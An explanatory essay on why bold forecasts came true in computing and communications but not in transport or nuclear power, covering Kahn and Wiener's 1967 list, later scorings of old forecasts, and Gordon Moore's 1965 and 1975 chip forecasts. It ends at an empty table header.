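# Technologies whose bold forecasts came true: computing and communications since the 1960s

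## Long-range technology forecasts and the case of computing

Long-range technology forecasting means predicting, ten years or more ahead, what machines will be able to do and how people will use them. It grew into a profession in the 1960s, mainly in the United States. When Time's *The Futurists* surveyed the field in February 1966, General Electric employed 200 scientists, economists and engineers in Santa Barbara to think about the future, on a budget of more than $7 million a year. The Hudson Institute, a research group co-founded by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, did similar work, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences supported a Commission on the Year 2000.

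Many of these forecasters expected the technologies that were advancing fastest in their day to keep advancing quickly. Time reported an estimate from the General Electric group that a dozen nuclear power stations, each with about thirty times the capacity of the Grand Coulee Dam, could meet all the electricity needs of the United States. The forecasters predicted with about equal confidence that passengers would travel by ballistic rocket to anywhere on earth in 40 minutes by 2000, and that people at home would dial a code and a computer would deliver the contents of libraries.

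In *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), an issue of the American Academy's journal Daedalus, Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener listed one hundred areas in which innovation would "almost certainly occur" within thirty-three years. The list includes giant supersonic jets, widespread nuclear reactors, pervasive business use of computers, home computers and "perhaps even two-way pocket phones". They grouped the items partly by how welcome or controversial each would be, but did not mark the computing items as more likely than the rest. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, quotes their 1967 book, *The Year 2000*, in which they wrote that responsible people could be found who would call each innovation very likely by 2000, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90 to 95 of the hundred cases.

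Nuclear power and faster air travel then fell far behind such expectations, but computing did not. In *The future is not what it used to be*, the economist John Kay (1998) compared ways of crossing the Atlantic: an ocean liner in 1939, a six-hour flight in 1969, and essentially the same flight in 1999. Kay wrote that someone who in 1966 had projected the historic pace of change in materials, transport, drugs and ways of living would have anticipated far more change than happened. The large exception was electronics, where the same method would have predicted too little change.

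Smil (2022) gives the numbers for that exception in *Explosive Power Beats Even Moore's Law*. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and half a century later the Apple chip with the most transistors had more than 50 billion. A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts, made from a material such as silicon. A small signal at one terminal controls whether current flows between two others. Computers store and process numbers as patterns of switches that are on or off, so more switches mean more memory or more calculation. Early machines used separate transistors, which workers wired together. An integrated circuit, or chip, is a single piece of silicon on which the manufacturer forms many transistors, their wiring and other components in one process. A microprocessor is a chip that holds the central calculating part of a computer.

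The record up to 1966 favoured bold forecasts, in computing and in other fields, so the forecasts that failed were not simply naive. Top American scientists had dismissed the idea of an accurate intercontinental missile soon after the Second World War, and Britain's Astronomer Royal had called space travel "utter bilge" in 1956, a year before Sputnik. Just after Sputnik, the director of the Fels Planetarium in Philadelphia predicted the first manned rocket into space for 1968 and a trip to the Moon for about 2000, but people had done both by 1969. Aircraft engineers had equally good reasons to be bold. Idle Words' *Web Design* (2014), a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, follows an imaginary Boeing engineer who grew up with airliners that flew at 170 kilometres an hour in the 1920s, then saw speeds reach 333 in the 1930s, 480 in the 1940s and nearly 1,000 in the 1950s. Speeds had doubled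 roughly every twelve years for most of a working life, and supersonic prototypes were already on the way. Cegłowski thinks the engineer "had every right" to expect more of the same, and judging by speed alone, that seems correct.

### How a trend becomes a forecast

Extrapolation means forecasting that a measured trend will continue at its past rate. Time called it the basic tool of the new profession. The sociologist Daniel Bell, who chaired the Commission on the Year 2000, told its members that "most forecasting is simple extrapolation of time series", and that he and others had come to distrust it for anything beyond a baseline. At the same session, which Daedalus printed, Roger Revelle recalled that a government planning body had projected in 1935 that there would be 165 million Americans by 1990. There were already 190 million in 1965. The man in charge had said that the figure would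 hold only if the low birth rates of the 1930s continued, but Revelle said that everybody accepted the figure and ignored the condition.

Anyone who extends a trend must also decide whether to assume growth by the same amount each year or by the same percentage. If a device's performance rises from 1 to 2 in its first two years, one forecaster might assume it will gain another 1 every two years, while another might assume it will double every two years.

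| Years from start | Adding 1 every two years | Doubling every two years | Base-10 logarithm of the doubling series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 32 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 11 | 1,024 | 3.0 |
| 30 | 16 | 32,768 | 4.5 |

The two forecasters agree about the first two years and differ by a factor of about 2,000 after thirty. The doubling series is an exponential trend, meaning growth (or decline) by a constant percentage per year. Its doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double, is two years. If the starting value is N₀ and the doubling time is T, the value after t years is

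N = N₀ × 2^(t/T).

A yearly growth rate r gives a doubling time of ln 2 / ln(1 + r) years. For low rates, this is close to 70 divided by the percentage rate. Doubling every two years corresponds to growth of about 41 percent a year.

The last column of the table shows why forecasters like logarithmic scales. Equal distances on these scales represent equal multiples, so 1 is as far from 10 as 10 is from 100. The logarithm of an exponential trend rises by the same amount every year, so the curve becomes a straight line. A forecaster can then extend the line with a ruler and read off a value for 2000. This method doesn't explain why the points lie on a line or predict when they will leave it.

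Real technologies differ enormously in the slope of that line. In IEEE Spectrum's *Moore’s Curse*, Vaclav Smil, a scholar of energy and technology, collected some representative rates. American corn yields have risen by 2 percent a year since 1950, which means a doubling in 35 years. The speed of intercontinental travel rose by an average of 5.6 percent a year between the ocean liners of 1900, at about 35 kilometres an hour, and the Boeing 707 of 1958, at 885. That is a doubling in about twelve and a half years. For microchips Smil uses a doubling time of 18 months and gives the rate as 46 percent a year. (This is a continuously compounded rate; counted from one year to the next, the same trend is 59 percent.)

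All of these trends are exponential, so the exponential shape alone did not set computing apart. Scientific American's *Moore's law found to apply beyond transistors* reports on research that found similar regularities in many industries. Doyne Farmer, one of the researchers, called the pattern "a much more general thing" than a peculiarity of computing. The trend in chips was unusual in how steep it was and how long it lasted.

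Extending the 1900–1958 trend in travel speed by another 42 years gives about 9,200 kilometres an hour for ordinary intercontinental travel in 2000. But Smil notes that speed has stayed essentially constant since the Boeing 707.

Small errors in the estimated growth rate matter a great deal over such periods. If the hypothetical device's performance doubles every three years instead of every two, it reaches 1,024 after thirty years, one thirty-second of the expected 32,768, and takes another fifteen years to get there. But the faster performance grows, the sooner it catches up with a forecast that was too high. Where performance doubles every two years, a forecast that is ten times too high for its date comes true less than seven years later, provided the trend continues. At the old growth rate of travel speed, it would take about four decades.

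Some forecasters of the period predicted growth faster than exponential. In *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (1961), the rocket engineer G. Harry Stine plotted the highest speed people had reached, first on foot and then by horse, ship, train, aircraft and rocket, and found that the curve bent upward even on logarithmic paper. Unlike an exponential, such a curve can reach infinity by a finite date, because each doubling takes less time than the one before. If successive doublings take 16, 8, 4 and 2 years, and so on, infinitely many fit within 32 years. Stine predicted "near-infinite speeds by 1982" from his curve, and concluded from a similar one that a single person would control the energy output of the sun by 1981.

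This looks absurd now, but the method had recently worked. By Stine's account, Air Force officers used the speed curve in 1953 to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital velocity late in 1957, which is when Sputnik flew. Broderick (1997), in *STINE*, objected that the curves merely linked "four or five quite disparate historical trajectories". Stine had partly recognized this problem, observing that the speed of each kind of vehicle rose sharply and then levelled off, so the overall curve could keep climbing only if a new kind of vehicle arrived in time. He admitted that he had no idea what the next one would be.

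Stine's computing forecast was also bold. He thought that by 1970 engineers might build a digital computer with as many circuits as the brain, which he put at four billion. No computer in 1970 came close. Many extravagant forecasts about computers failed, so the puzzle is only why forecasts that extended measured trends did much better in computing than in other fields.

### Four ways for a forecast to be right

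A forecast can come true in several ways, which people often don't distinguish when they look back at old predictions. It can be right about the rate of a trend, such as how quickly the number of components on a chip doubles, or about the level a technology reaches by a given date. It can also correctly predict a new use for the technology, or the size of its market, measured by how many people buy the product or how much they spend.

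Suppose a forecaster in 1970 predicts that the first electronic pocket translator will hold 1,000 words that year and that capacity will double every two years, reaching about a million words by 1990. She also predicts that travellers will use translators to read menus and ask directions, and that manufacturers will sell ten million of them in 1990. The first model actually holds only 250 words. Capacity does double every two years, so translators hold 256,000 words by 1990. Travellers do use them to read menus, but most tourists are content with a phrase book, and manufacturers sell only 200,000 translators that year.

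She forecast both the rate and the application exactly right. The level she forecast for 1990 was four times too high, which means she expected it four years too early, and her market forecast was fifty times too high. A historian interested in engineering would therefore judge her forecasts much more favorably than an investor who had built a factory on her advice.

Whether a forecast counts as accurate can depend on the test used. The marketing scholar Steven Schnaars examined technological predictions in the book *Megamistakes*, and about 20 percent proved accurate, according to *Flawed Forecasts*, a review of the book in The Christian Science Monitor. *What lessons from Megamistakes continue to apply*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, points out that many of the failed forecasts were wrong only about timing, and that a number of them had come true in the 25 years since. Both judgements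 can be reasonable, depending on the purpose. A company that must recover its investment within five years has good reason to count a product that arrives twenty years late as a miss, but someone asking whether forecasters understood where a technology was heading should be more lenient.

Forecasters also have to predict the market for a technology, which engineering trends do not show. In *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko argues that the main problem in the field is predicting what people will want to do with an invention. Forecasters can err in either direction. Odlyzko agrees that technology forecasts are generally too optimistic, but he lists computers and wireless telephones, and before them cars and railways, among the inventions whose success surprised people. The forecasters of 1966 knew about the problem. Some of those whom *Time*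 consulted were sure that shopping from home by video phone, "while entirely feasible", would flop because women liked to leave the house and handle the goods.

The four kinds of success also differ in how strongly they demonstrate foresight. "Pervasive business use of computers" includes no number, so a generous judge could count it as correct at almost any level of use. A stated doubling time, as in Gordon Moore's chip forecasts of 1965 and 1975, is much easier to refute because anyone can count the components on next year's chip. A numerical rate that holds for decades is therefore stronger evidence of foresight than an application that eventually appears, although it does not predict how people will use the components.

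### What needs explaining

The contrast between computing and the other fast technologies of the 1960s raises three questions. The first is which forecasts held, and in which of these senses. The second is what distinguished the technologies in those forecasts from those that stalled. The third is which group artificial intelligence resembles, a field where forecasters are again extending steep trends many years ahead.

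Hindsight makes the middle question hard to answer. Computing is in the comparison because it succeeded, and anyone who studies a success will find features to credit. The economist William Nordhaus similarly warned in Scientific American that regular laws of improvement work, almost by definition, only for technologies that survive. A useful explanation must therefore rest on features that an observer could have checked in the 1960s, before the outcome was known, and that aircraft and reactors lacked at the time. Applying the comparison to artificial intelligence also requires specifying which trend is being compared. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, can grow because chips improve or because companies buy more of them, and these two sources of growth may reach their limits at different times.

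## The Year 2000 list of 1967 and how its forecasts scored

Kahn and Wiener's list of a hundred innovations began as background material for a committee. Soon after the American Academy set up the Commission on the Year 2000 in October 1965, its members decided they needed "baselines for the future", a compilation of likely developments to argue from, and asked Kahn to provide it. Muehlhauser quotes this account from Daniel Bell's introduction to *The Year 2000*. Kahn and Wiener assembled the book from five years of work at the Hudson Institute, most of it on long social, economic and political trends. The list of technologies fills only five pages.

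In Daedalus they said that each item had to be important enough to make a significant change by itself, and that none could be an obvious minor improvement. But they included the last fifty partly to demonstrate that such a list "can be produced fairly easily". They thanked four people for suggestions, including G. Harry Stine, the engineer who had forecast near-infinite speeds by 1982. They gave no trend or calculation to support any single item. Only two of the hundred items include a price: a small battery-operated television for less than $20, and black-and-white copying for less than a cent a page.

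They stated their confidence in words, and not quite consistently. In Daedalus they wrote that the innovations would "almost certainly" occur, but used only "likely" in the list's heading. In the book's heading, which also has the remark about agreeing in 90 to 95 cases, they used "very likely". They followed the hundred with 25 less likely innovations, "even money bets, give or take a factor of five", and then ten radical possibilities that they did not expect by 2000, if ever. Elsewhere in the book they denied that they were trying to "predict" any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser takes this denial to cover the broad scenarios and not the list, which seems the most natural way to reconcile the denial with the list.

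### Albright's panel

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, put the hundred forecasts to eight judges with experience in a range of sciences, in industry and in universities. Each judge worked independently and gave every forecast a mark from 1 to 5:

| Mark | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bingo | A truly remarkable prediction that came true |
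| 2 | Okay | A good prediction that came true |
| 3 | Not Yet | It might still happen |
| 4 | Oops | Just wrong |
| 5 | What? | The judge wonders what the forecasters were thinking |

Albright averaged the eight marks and counted a forecast as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45 percent passed. Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields: computers and communication, transport and infrastructure, aerospace, defense, materials, health, biotechnology and agriculture, the environment, and lifestyle. About 80 percent passed in computers and communication, compared with about half or less in every other field.

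The four best-rated forecasts were inexpensive high-capacity communication, local and worldwide; pervasive business use of computers; direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers; and multiple uses for lasers and masers (the microwave equivalent of lasers). The four worst-rated were human hibernation for months or years, hibernation for hours or days, nuclear explosives for mining and power generation, and an inexpensive, reasonably effective ground-based defence against ballistic missiles.

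Albright attributes the gap to trends already visible in 1967. The technologies used in computers and communications had been getting cheaper and more capable for years. Greater capability made more complex applications possible, and lower costs let more people experiment, learn and contribute improvements, which kept the trends going. He advises forecasters to look for other technologies with the same pattern.

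This explains why the computing forecasts came true, but it is a weaker explanation of how Kahn and Wiener could have known that they would. They did not say they were more confident about the computing items than about hibernation. The speed of intercontinental travel had also followed a long, steady trend, rising for more than half a century by 1958. Anyone following Albright's advice in 1967 would have needed another reason to trust the computing trend and not the travel trend.

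### How much depends on the scoring

Albright's rule for a hit can produce odd results. If seven judges mark a forecast "Okay" and the eighth marks it "Not Yet", the average is 2.125 and the forecast fails, though seven of the eight think it came true. If four judges say "Bingo" and four say "Not Yet", the average is 2 and it passes. The average mixes whether the innovation arrived with how impressive the prediction was. Judges in the early 2000s may have found the computing forecasts especially impressive, which would have widened the gap between the fields. Muehlhauser notes that averaging such marks is technically inappropriate, but he guesses, without access to the individual marks, that it makes little difference to the overall result.

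The wording of the list also leaves a lot to the judge's interpretation. Albright's panelists differed greatly on how many of the hundred items had happened. They agreed most about plainly worded items, such as satellite broadcasting, and least about items like "new techniques for keeping physically fit". The futurist Andy Hines, a former colleague of Albright's, was curious about the low score and graded the list himself, trying to be strict. He found that 49 percent of the items had clearly occurred by the turn of the century and another 25 percent were close. Rantanen (2007), a Finnish technology journalist, counted only about 20 successes. He put lasers, which Albright's judges had placed in the top four, among the eighty items that had failed or remained unclear, because people used them less than Kahn and Wiener had predicted.

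The overall score therefore lies between 20 and 50 percent, depending on the grader. The gap between computing and other fields may vary less, since a strict grader would presumably be strict about everything, but neither Hines nor Rantanen broke the score down by field.

The fields are also small. They average eleven items each, and about fifteen of the list's hundred items plainly concern computers or communications. Suppose that Albright's field held fifteen items, of which twelve were hits. Fifteen items drawn at random from a list with 45 hits would include twelve or more hits about once in 300 draws. But any of the nine fields could have stood out by luck, and the chance that at least one would do this well is about one in thirty. If the field held only ten items, with eight hits, the corresponding chance is nearly one in five.

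The items weren't independent, either. Once electronics and transmission became cheap, pagers, home computers and video links could all follow. The panel may in effect have counted two or three successful bets many times. Those bets were still good, but a score of 80 percent on fifteen related items is weaker evidence of foresight than the same score on unrelated ones.

### Overconfidence and the missing baseline

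Muehlhauser argues that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident, and he bases this on their second list. "Even money, give or take a factor of five" means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between about 17 and 83 percent. If all 25 items on that list were less likely than the main hundred, Kahn and Wiener must have given each of the hundred a probability above 83 percent. They should then have expected at least 83 hits, and they got about 45. Muehlhauser allows for a milder reading, in which they gave most of the items a 65 to 90 percent chance, but even then they were too confident. For comparison, he cites a review of experiments in which untrained people answered general-knowledge questions of medium or high difficulty. When they said they were 90 percent sure, they were right 70 to 80 percent of the time.

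The argument that the forecasts were overconfident seems right for the list as a whole. But in computers and communication, 80 percent of the forecasts came true, which is close to what the wording implied. Nearly all of the shortfall came from the other eight fields, and nothing in the text suggests that the authors expected this difference.

The 80 percent is hard to judge without knowing how difficult the forecasts were, and there is no baseline because nobody in 1967 polled other experts about the same hundred items. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found the same problem in other large scorings of old forecasts, along with vague wording and unstated confidence, and concluded that it is difficult to learn much of value from them. Perhaps the closest comparison is with Japan's official forecasts of the 1970s. Rantanen reports that in 1996 the Japanese Science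 and Technology Agency reviewed a forecast from 1970–71 and found that 26 percent of its 588 topics had come about. For a second forecast, from 1976, the figure was 21 percent of 549 topics. By Albright's count, Kahn and Wiener did much better, but the Japanese topics may have been harder or more specific.

### Were the computing items bold?

Some of the forecasts on the 1967 list were not bold. Steven Schnaars, who wrote *Megamistakes*, and Sergio Carvalho studied predictions about computers made between the mid-1940s and 1964, by which time computers were a clear commercial success. According to the abstract of their 2004 paper, which the IT History Society reproduces, the only period in which experts failed to foresee how computers would change people's lives was before 1950. "Pervasive business use of computers" was therefore a fairly safe prediction by 1967, and it became one of the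 four best-rated items.

Other forecasts on the list were more ambitious. Kahn and Wiener expected cheap worldwide communication by "light pipes", now called optical fibres, when no telephone company carried traffic over them. They also thought that computers would help with translation and medical diagnosis and serve "to some degree, as a general intellectual collaborator", though few people in 2000 would have described a computer as a collaborator.

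Kay thinks *The Year 2000* missed the most important development, which was miniaturisation and processing so cheap that people would own a computer instead of using a terminal connected to a giant central one. The list partly supports him, since one item is shared computers that homes and businesses would pay for by the meter. But another is "home computers to 'run' the household and communicate with outside world", and a third mentions personal electronic equipment for computing. The forecasters seem to have foreseen what people would do with computers at home, without settling on what kind of machine they would use.

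Kay's larger point is that projecting past progress fell short only in electronics, though he supports it with examples, not measurements. If he is right, the 80 percent doesn't show how timid the electronics forecasts were, because a checklist counts a technology that only just arrives the same as one that exceeds its forecast a thousandfold.

A forecast that includes a number can miss by being too low. In 1972 the mathematician John Kemeny, then president of Dartmouth College, said it was reasonable to assume that computers would be ten times as fast by 1990. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Kemeny's Crystal Ball* scored this as a miss, because computers were 2,250 times as fast 25 years after the forecast. Steady growth at that pace would have made them about 260 times as fast by 1990. If Kemeny had predicted only "much faster computers", his forecast would have counted as a hit. Almost all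 of Kahn and Wiener's computing forecasts are similarly loose, because they predict applications rather than rates or levels. Their success therefore doesn't establish that anyone in 1967 knew how fast computing would improve.

### Other studies of old forecasts

Outside computing, the 1967 list did about as well as American forecasters usually had. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared predictions from those fifty years with what followed and found that less than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular subject was unrelated to it. Forecasts that things would stay the same were about as accurate as forecasts of change. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. This may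 have helped Kahn and Wiener, since most of their items name only a technology, not its effects. If Wise is right about expertise, their good score on computers is also unlikely to have come from understanding computers better than medicine or transport.

A more recent study, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), appears to contradict Albright. It tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, as were near-term forecasts than long-term ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti,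 2018) gives the study's success rates as 38 to 39 percent for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14 percent for those of eleven years or more.

The field of technology was one of the seven attributes without a significant effect. Yet forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than the rest, and Fye and colleagues wrote that their data did not explain this. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), Carie Mullins, one of the four researchers, extended the initial analysis from 310 forecasts to 1,055, and those about computers and robots were again more accurate.

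The two results don't really conflict. Kahn and Wiener's forecasts all came from the same book, had the same deadline and seem from the list to have rested mainly on judgement. Differences in method or horizon therefore can't explain why computing did better than the other fields. In a sample that mixes many methods and horizons, a real effect of field could be too small to distinguish from chance. The success rates differ partly because Fye and colleagues looked at forecasts that named a year for each event, whereas Kahn and Wiener's innovations could arrive at any time in 33 years.

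New Space Economy suggests that computing forecasts may do better because computing produces more measurements for quantitative forecasters to use. This could explain the pattern in the larger samples, but it explains the 1967 list poorly, since that list contains hardly any numbers.

Later attempts to score individual futurists have mostly shown how much the result depends on the scorer. According to the blog Cold Takes, Arb Research scored hundreds of predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, then had a language model score one of Asimov's articles on the same scale of right, ambiguous and wrong. The model and Arb's human judges agreed on seven of the ten predictions that both had picked out. Scorers disagreed more about Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who bases his forecasts on exponential trends.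 An admirer put his accuracy at 86 percent, while Dan Luu checked the same list of predictions and put it at 7 percent.

Luu's explanation for Kurzweil's failures is directly relevant to Albright's advice. Around 2000 Kurzweil extended the curve of computer performance without examining the mechanism behind it, and expected the growth rate itself to keep rising. By Luu's account, semiconductor engineers already knew that the recent acceleration was temporary and that smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed. Luu found that people who knew the industry deeply, such as Bill Gates and Nathan Myhrvold at Microsoft, made better forecasts. This is in tension with Wise's finding about expertise, and Luu concedes that choosing the successful forecasters from memory may have biased the comparison.

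## Gordon Moore's chip forecasts of 1965 and 1975

Unlike Kahn and Wiener's list, Gordon Moore's two forecasts include a measured trend, a rate of growth and a date. In 1965 Moore, a chemist who ran the research laboratory at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, projected that the number of components (transistors, resistors, diodes and capacitors) on a chip would double every year for ten years. In 1975, by then a co-founder of Intel, he projected that the doubling time would lengthen to two years. Both forecasts became known as Moore's law. Many early chips had more resistors than transistors, as the lithography specialist Chris Mack points out in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*.

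### What executives expected in 1964

Others in the industry also made projections. At an engineering convention in March 1964, six executives discussed the future of integrated circuits, and IEEE Spectrum (1964) printed edited versions of their talks that June. Robert Noyce, Moore's colleague at Fairchild, said that military and space customers would take more than 95 percent of that year's chips, and perhaps still 55 percent in 1970. Leonard Maier of General Electric expected commercial computers to use 60 to 70 million circuits a year by 1974.

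Patrick Haggerty, the president of Texas Instruments, gave the most elaborate market forecast. He began with expected American sales of electronic equipment in 1973, estimated how much of that would be spent on circuits, and asked what share chips could replace without raising the cost. This gave a potential market of $1.5 billion, which he halved to $750 million to allow for the industry's limits, compared with $21.4 million in 1963. He mostly treated chips as substitutes for circuits that people would have bought anyway, though he thought lower costs might eventually enlarge the whole market.

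Harry Knowles of Westinghouse looked at the engineering instead. Existing methods could fit about 800 gates (small circuits that each perform one logical operation) on a square inch of silicon, with tolerances of 8 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). Knowles said that if engineers reduced the tolerances to half a micron, a square inch would hold about 16,000 gates. His figures imply about 160,000, because he also said each circuit's area would shrink by a factor of slightly over 200. He also showed a curve of cost against complexity, whose low point shifted towards more complex circuits as manufacturing improved. Moore built his 1965 article around a very similar curve.

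In *Moore's Law at 40* (2006), Moore remembered the panel differently, with Haggerty forecasting 750 million gates a year, Knowles 250,000 gates on a wafer, and Lester Hogan of Motorola a cost of $10 per wafer. Together, these figures implied that the whole industry would need only 3,000 wafers a year, at a total cost of $30,000. Moore concluded that Haggerty, whom he had thought the most perceptive, had been the most wrong, because his figure was far too low. But in print, Haggerty's 750 million was a number of dollars, and Hogan's $10 was what a wafer already cost to process. The speakers may have said other things aloud, but it seems risky to score old forecasts from memory, even that of someone who was there.

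### The cheapest number of components

Moore first presented his prediction in December 1964, in a talk to a local professional society. According to Live Science's *Science history*, he ultimately aimed to sell more chips. The trade magazine Electronics published the prediction in April 1965 as *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, whose central argument is about cost.

Manufacturers make many chips at once on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer, then cut them apart and package them. For a simple circuit, the silicon and the package cost nearly the same whether the chip holds five components or ten, so adding components makes each one cheaper. But more components mean more chances for a defect to ruin the chip, so the yield, the share of chips that work, falls. Beyond some point the falling yield raises the cost of each working component, which makes the curve of cost per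 component U-shaped.

In a simple model, every chip costs $10 to make and package, and the yield of a chip with n components is e^(−n/50). The cost per working component is then 10 / (n × e^(−n/50)) dollars.

| Components on the chip | Share of chips that work | Cost per working component |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | $1.22 |
| 25 | 61% | $0.66 |
| 50 | 37% | $0.54 |
| 100 | 14% | $0.74 |
| 200 | 2% | $2.73 |

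In this model, the cost per component is lowest for a chip with 50 components. If cleaner manufacturing changes the 50 in the yield formula to 100, the cost is lowest at 100 components, and each component costs half as much. Better yields therefore make existing chips cheaper and make larger ones worth building.

Moore estimated that in 1965 the cost per component was lowest on a chip with 50 components. He expected that number to rise to about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much. He based his forecast for 1975 on a second graph, which showed how the number of components had grown. According to the Computer History Museum, he drew its line through five data points. The first was a single transistor that Fairchild had introduced in 1959, and the last was a chip with about 60 components that the company had not yet released. The points between them were early Fairchild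 integrated circuits.

These points lay close to a line showing the number of components doubling every year, from one in 1959 to 64 (2⁶) in 1965. Ten more years of doubling would give 65,536 (2¹⁶) in 1975, which Moore rounded to 65,000. He called the long-term rate "a bit more uncertain" but saw no reason why it should change much for at least ten years.

The two projections in the article don't quite agree. Growth from 50 components to 1,000 in five years means doubling about every 14 months, and at that pace a chip would hold only 20,000 components in 1975. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995), Moore said he had only wanted to get across that the technology had a future, at a time when many customers still preferred to design their own circuits from separate parts.

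### Why Moore saw no barrier

Five points from one company are weak evidence for a thousandfold increase. The article is more persuasive where Moore asks what might prevent it.

Moore's forecast of 65,000 components on a chip by 1975 didn't depend on anyone learning to make smaller transistors. He wrote that the tolerances manufacturers already used let them place transistors two thousandths of an inch apart. That is 500 to the inch, or 250,000 to the square inch, so 65,000 components would need only about a quarter of a square inch. A chip that size would fit on existing wafers, which were an inch or more across. Moore assumed that wiring would waste no space, which he thought realistic because engineers were already stacking metal connections in layers.

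The critics' main objection was yield, the share of components that work. By Moore's later account, only 10 to 20 percent of transistors worked at the time. If each has a 20 percent chance of working, and the chances are independent, a circuit of eight will work about three times in a million. Mack explains that the chances are not independent, because defects occupy particular spots on the wafer. One flaw can destroy several neighbouring transistors while other areas are clean, and eight closely packed transistors turned out to have roughly the same yield as one. Moore also argued that nothing fundamental prevented a yield of 100 percent, since chip manufacturing has no equivalent of the thermodynamic limit that often caps the yield of a chemical reaction. Manufacturers had little reason to improve yields because packaging cost far more than the silicon inside.

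Heat looked like a more serious problem. Moore admitted that an ordinary fast computer would glow if engineers squeezed it into the volume of its components alone. But a chip is flat, so every heat source is close to a surface that can be cooled. In addition, most of the power goes into charging the connecting wires, which are short on a chip. Moore added that shrinking a circuit would let it run faster at the same power per unit area, an idea that IBM engineers turned into exact rules in 1974.

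Moore was less certain that anyone would want such large chips. Designing one was expensive, and a manufacturer might sell only a few of each kind. He wrote that it might be cheaper to build large systems from smaller chips in separate packages.

### How a 16,384-bit memory met the forecast

In a talk published as *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore compared the trend line he had projected in 1965 with the chips made since. The most complex was a 16,384-bit memory built as a charge-coupled device (CCD), which holds each bit as a packet of electric charge and passes the packets along a row of electrodes.

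Moore had forecast 65,000 components on a chip. He counted two components for each bit of a 16,384-bit memory, which gives 32,768. That is half the forecast, or nine doublings instead of ten, and the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s foundation stone* (2015) quotes him as saying that this "still followed pretty well along the curve". Semiconductor Digest notes that the chip had only about 16,000 transistors, which is a quarter of the forecast number, although Moore had forecast components, not transistors.

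Moore had also changed what he was measuring. The 1965 article predicted the number of components per chip at which each component would be cheapest, whereas the 1975 graph showed the most complex chips on sale. Moore argued that the two numbers must be close because the cost per component rises steeply beyond its minimum. This is reasonable, but he gave no cost figures to show that it held for the memory chip.

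Even by the strictest count, few ten-year forecasts of a thousandfold change have been as accurate as Moore's 1965 forecast. At yearly doubling, half the predicted number of components means that the forecast was one year too early, and a quarter means two years.

### Why doubling slowed to two years

Before forecasting the next ten years, Moore split the growth in components per chip since 1959 into three factors. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area. Manufacturers had also narrowed the lines on them from about 25 microns to 5. Finer lines save space in both directions, so Moore's fitted trend gave about 32 times as many components per unit of area. Together, these two factors explained a 640-fold increase. He attributed the rest to "circuit and device cleverness", such as removing the empty strips that insulated components from one another.

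| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Growth factor | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | about 20 | 4.3 |
| Finer lines and spaces | about 32 | 5.0 |
| Circuit and device cleverness | about 100 | 6.7 |
| All three multiplied | about 65,000 | 16.0 |

Moore estimated the contribution of cleverness indirectly, by dividing 65,000 by 640, which left a factor of about 100. But 65,000 was the figure on his forecast line. If he had used his own count of 32,768 components, the factor would have been only about 50.

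Moore then considered how much further each factor could go. Chips could keep growing as long as manufacturers reduced the density of defects. No physical law required those defects, so growth depended on whether reducing them was worth the effort. Lines could also become much finer. Engineers had already made single devices with features smaller than one micron, so Moore expected no basic problem until lines narrowed to about one micron, which would allow some 25 times as many components in the same area.

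Cleverness was different because it worked by removing wasted space, and a CCD memory had almost none left. Its storage elements sat side by side at the smallest possible spacing, with no separate electrical contacts inside the array. Moore thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four. After that, only larger chips and finer lines would remain, and these had supplied a little over half of the doublings. He rounded this to half and so forecast a doubling every two years instead of every year.

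Without the rounding, the table gives 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one about every 21 months. Moore found in 1995 that chips had followed this faster rate more closely than the two-year one, and said he would have had more reason to be proud if he had trusted his own data.

Moore's larger mistake was the timing of the slowdown. He knew that Intel was about to announce a 64-kilobit CCD memory and was working on a 256-kilobit one, so he expected yearly doubling to last until about 1980. Neither became a product. Packaging materials emitted alpha particles, a form of radiation that could randomly erase stored charge, and CCDs were especially sensitive to it. The yearly doubling ended at once. "I knew too much", Moore wrote later. His analysis of what drove the trend had given nearly the right answer, but his inside knowledge of Intel's next products made the forecast worse.

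### The forecasts against later chips

In 1975 Moore expected chips with "several million components" within ten years. Doubling 32,768 components every year until 1980 and every two years after that gives about 6 million in 1985. Memory makers were then introducing one-megabit chips, which had about 2 million components, a transistor and a capacitor for each bit. The forecast was roughly three times too high, mainly because Moore expected yearly doubling to continue for five more years.

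Moore's predicted growth rate held up much better than his predictions of the number of components per chip. Processors provide a longer record than any single kind of memory, so the table below tracks them, starting with the 2,300 transistors of Intel's first microprocessor in 1971. The counts for 2010 and 2015 come from the Computer History Museum, and the others come from the manufacturers.

| Year | Chip | Transistors | Doubling every two years from 1971 |
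|---|---|---|---|
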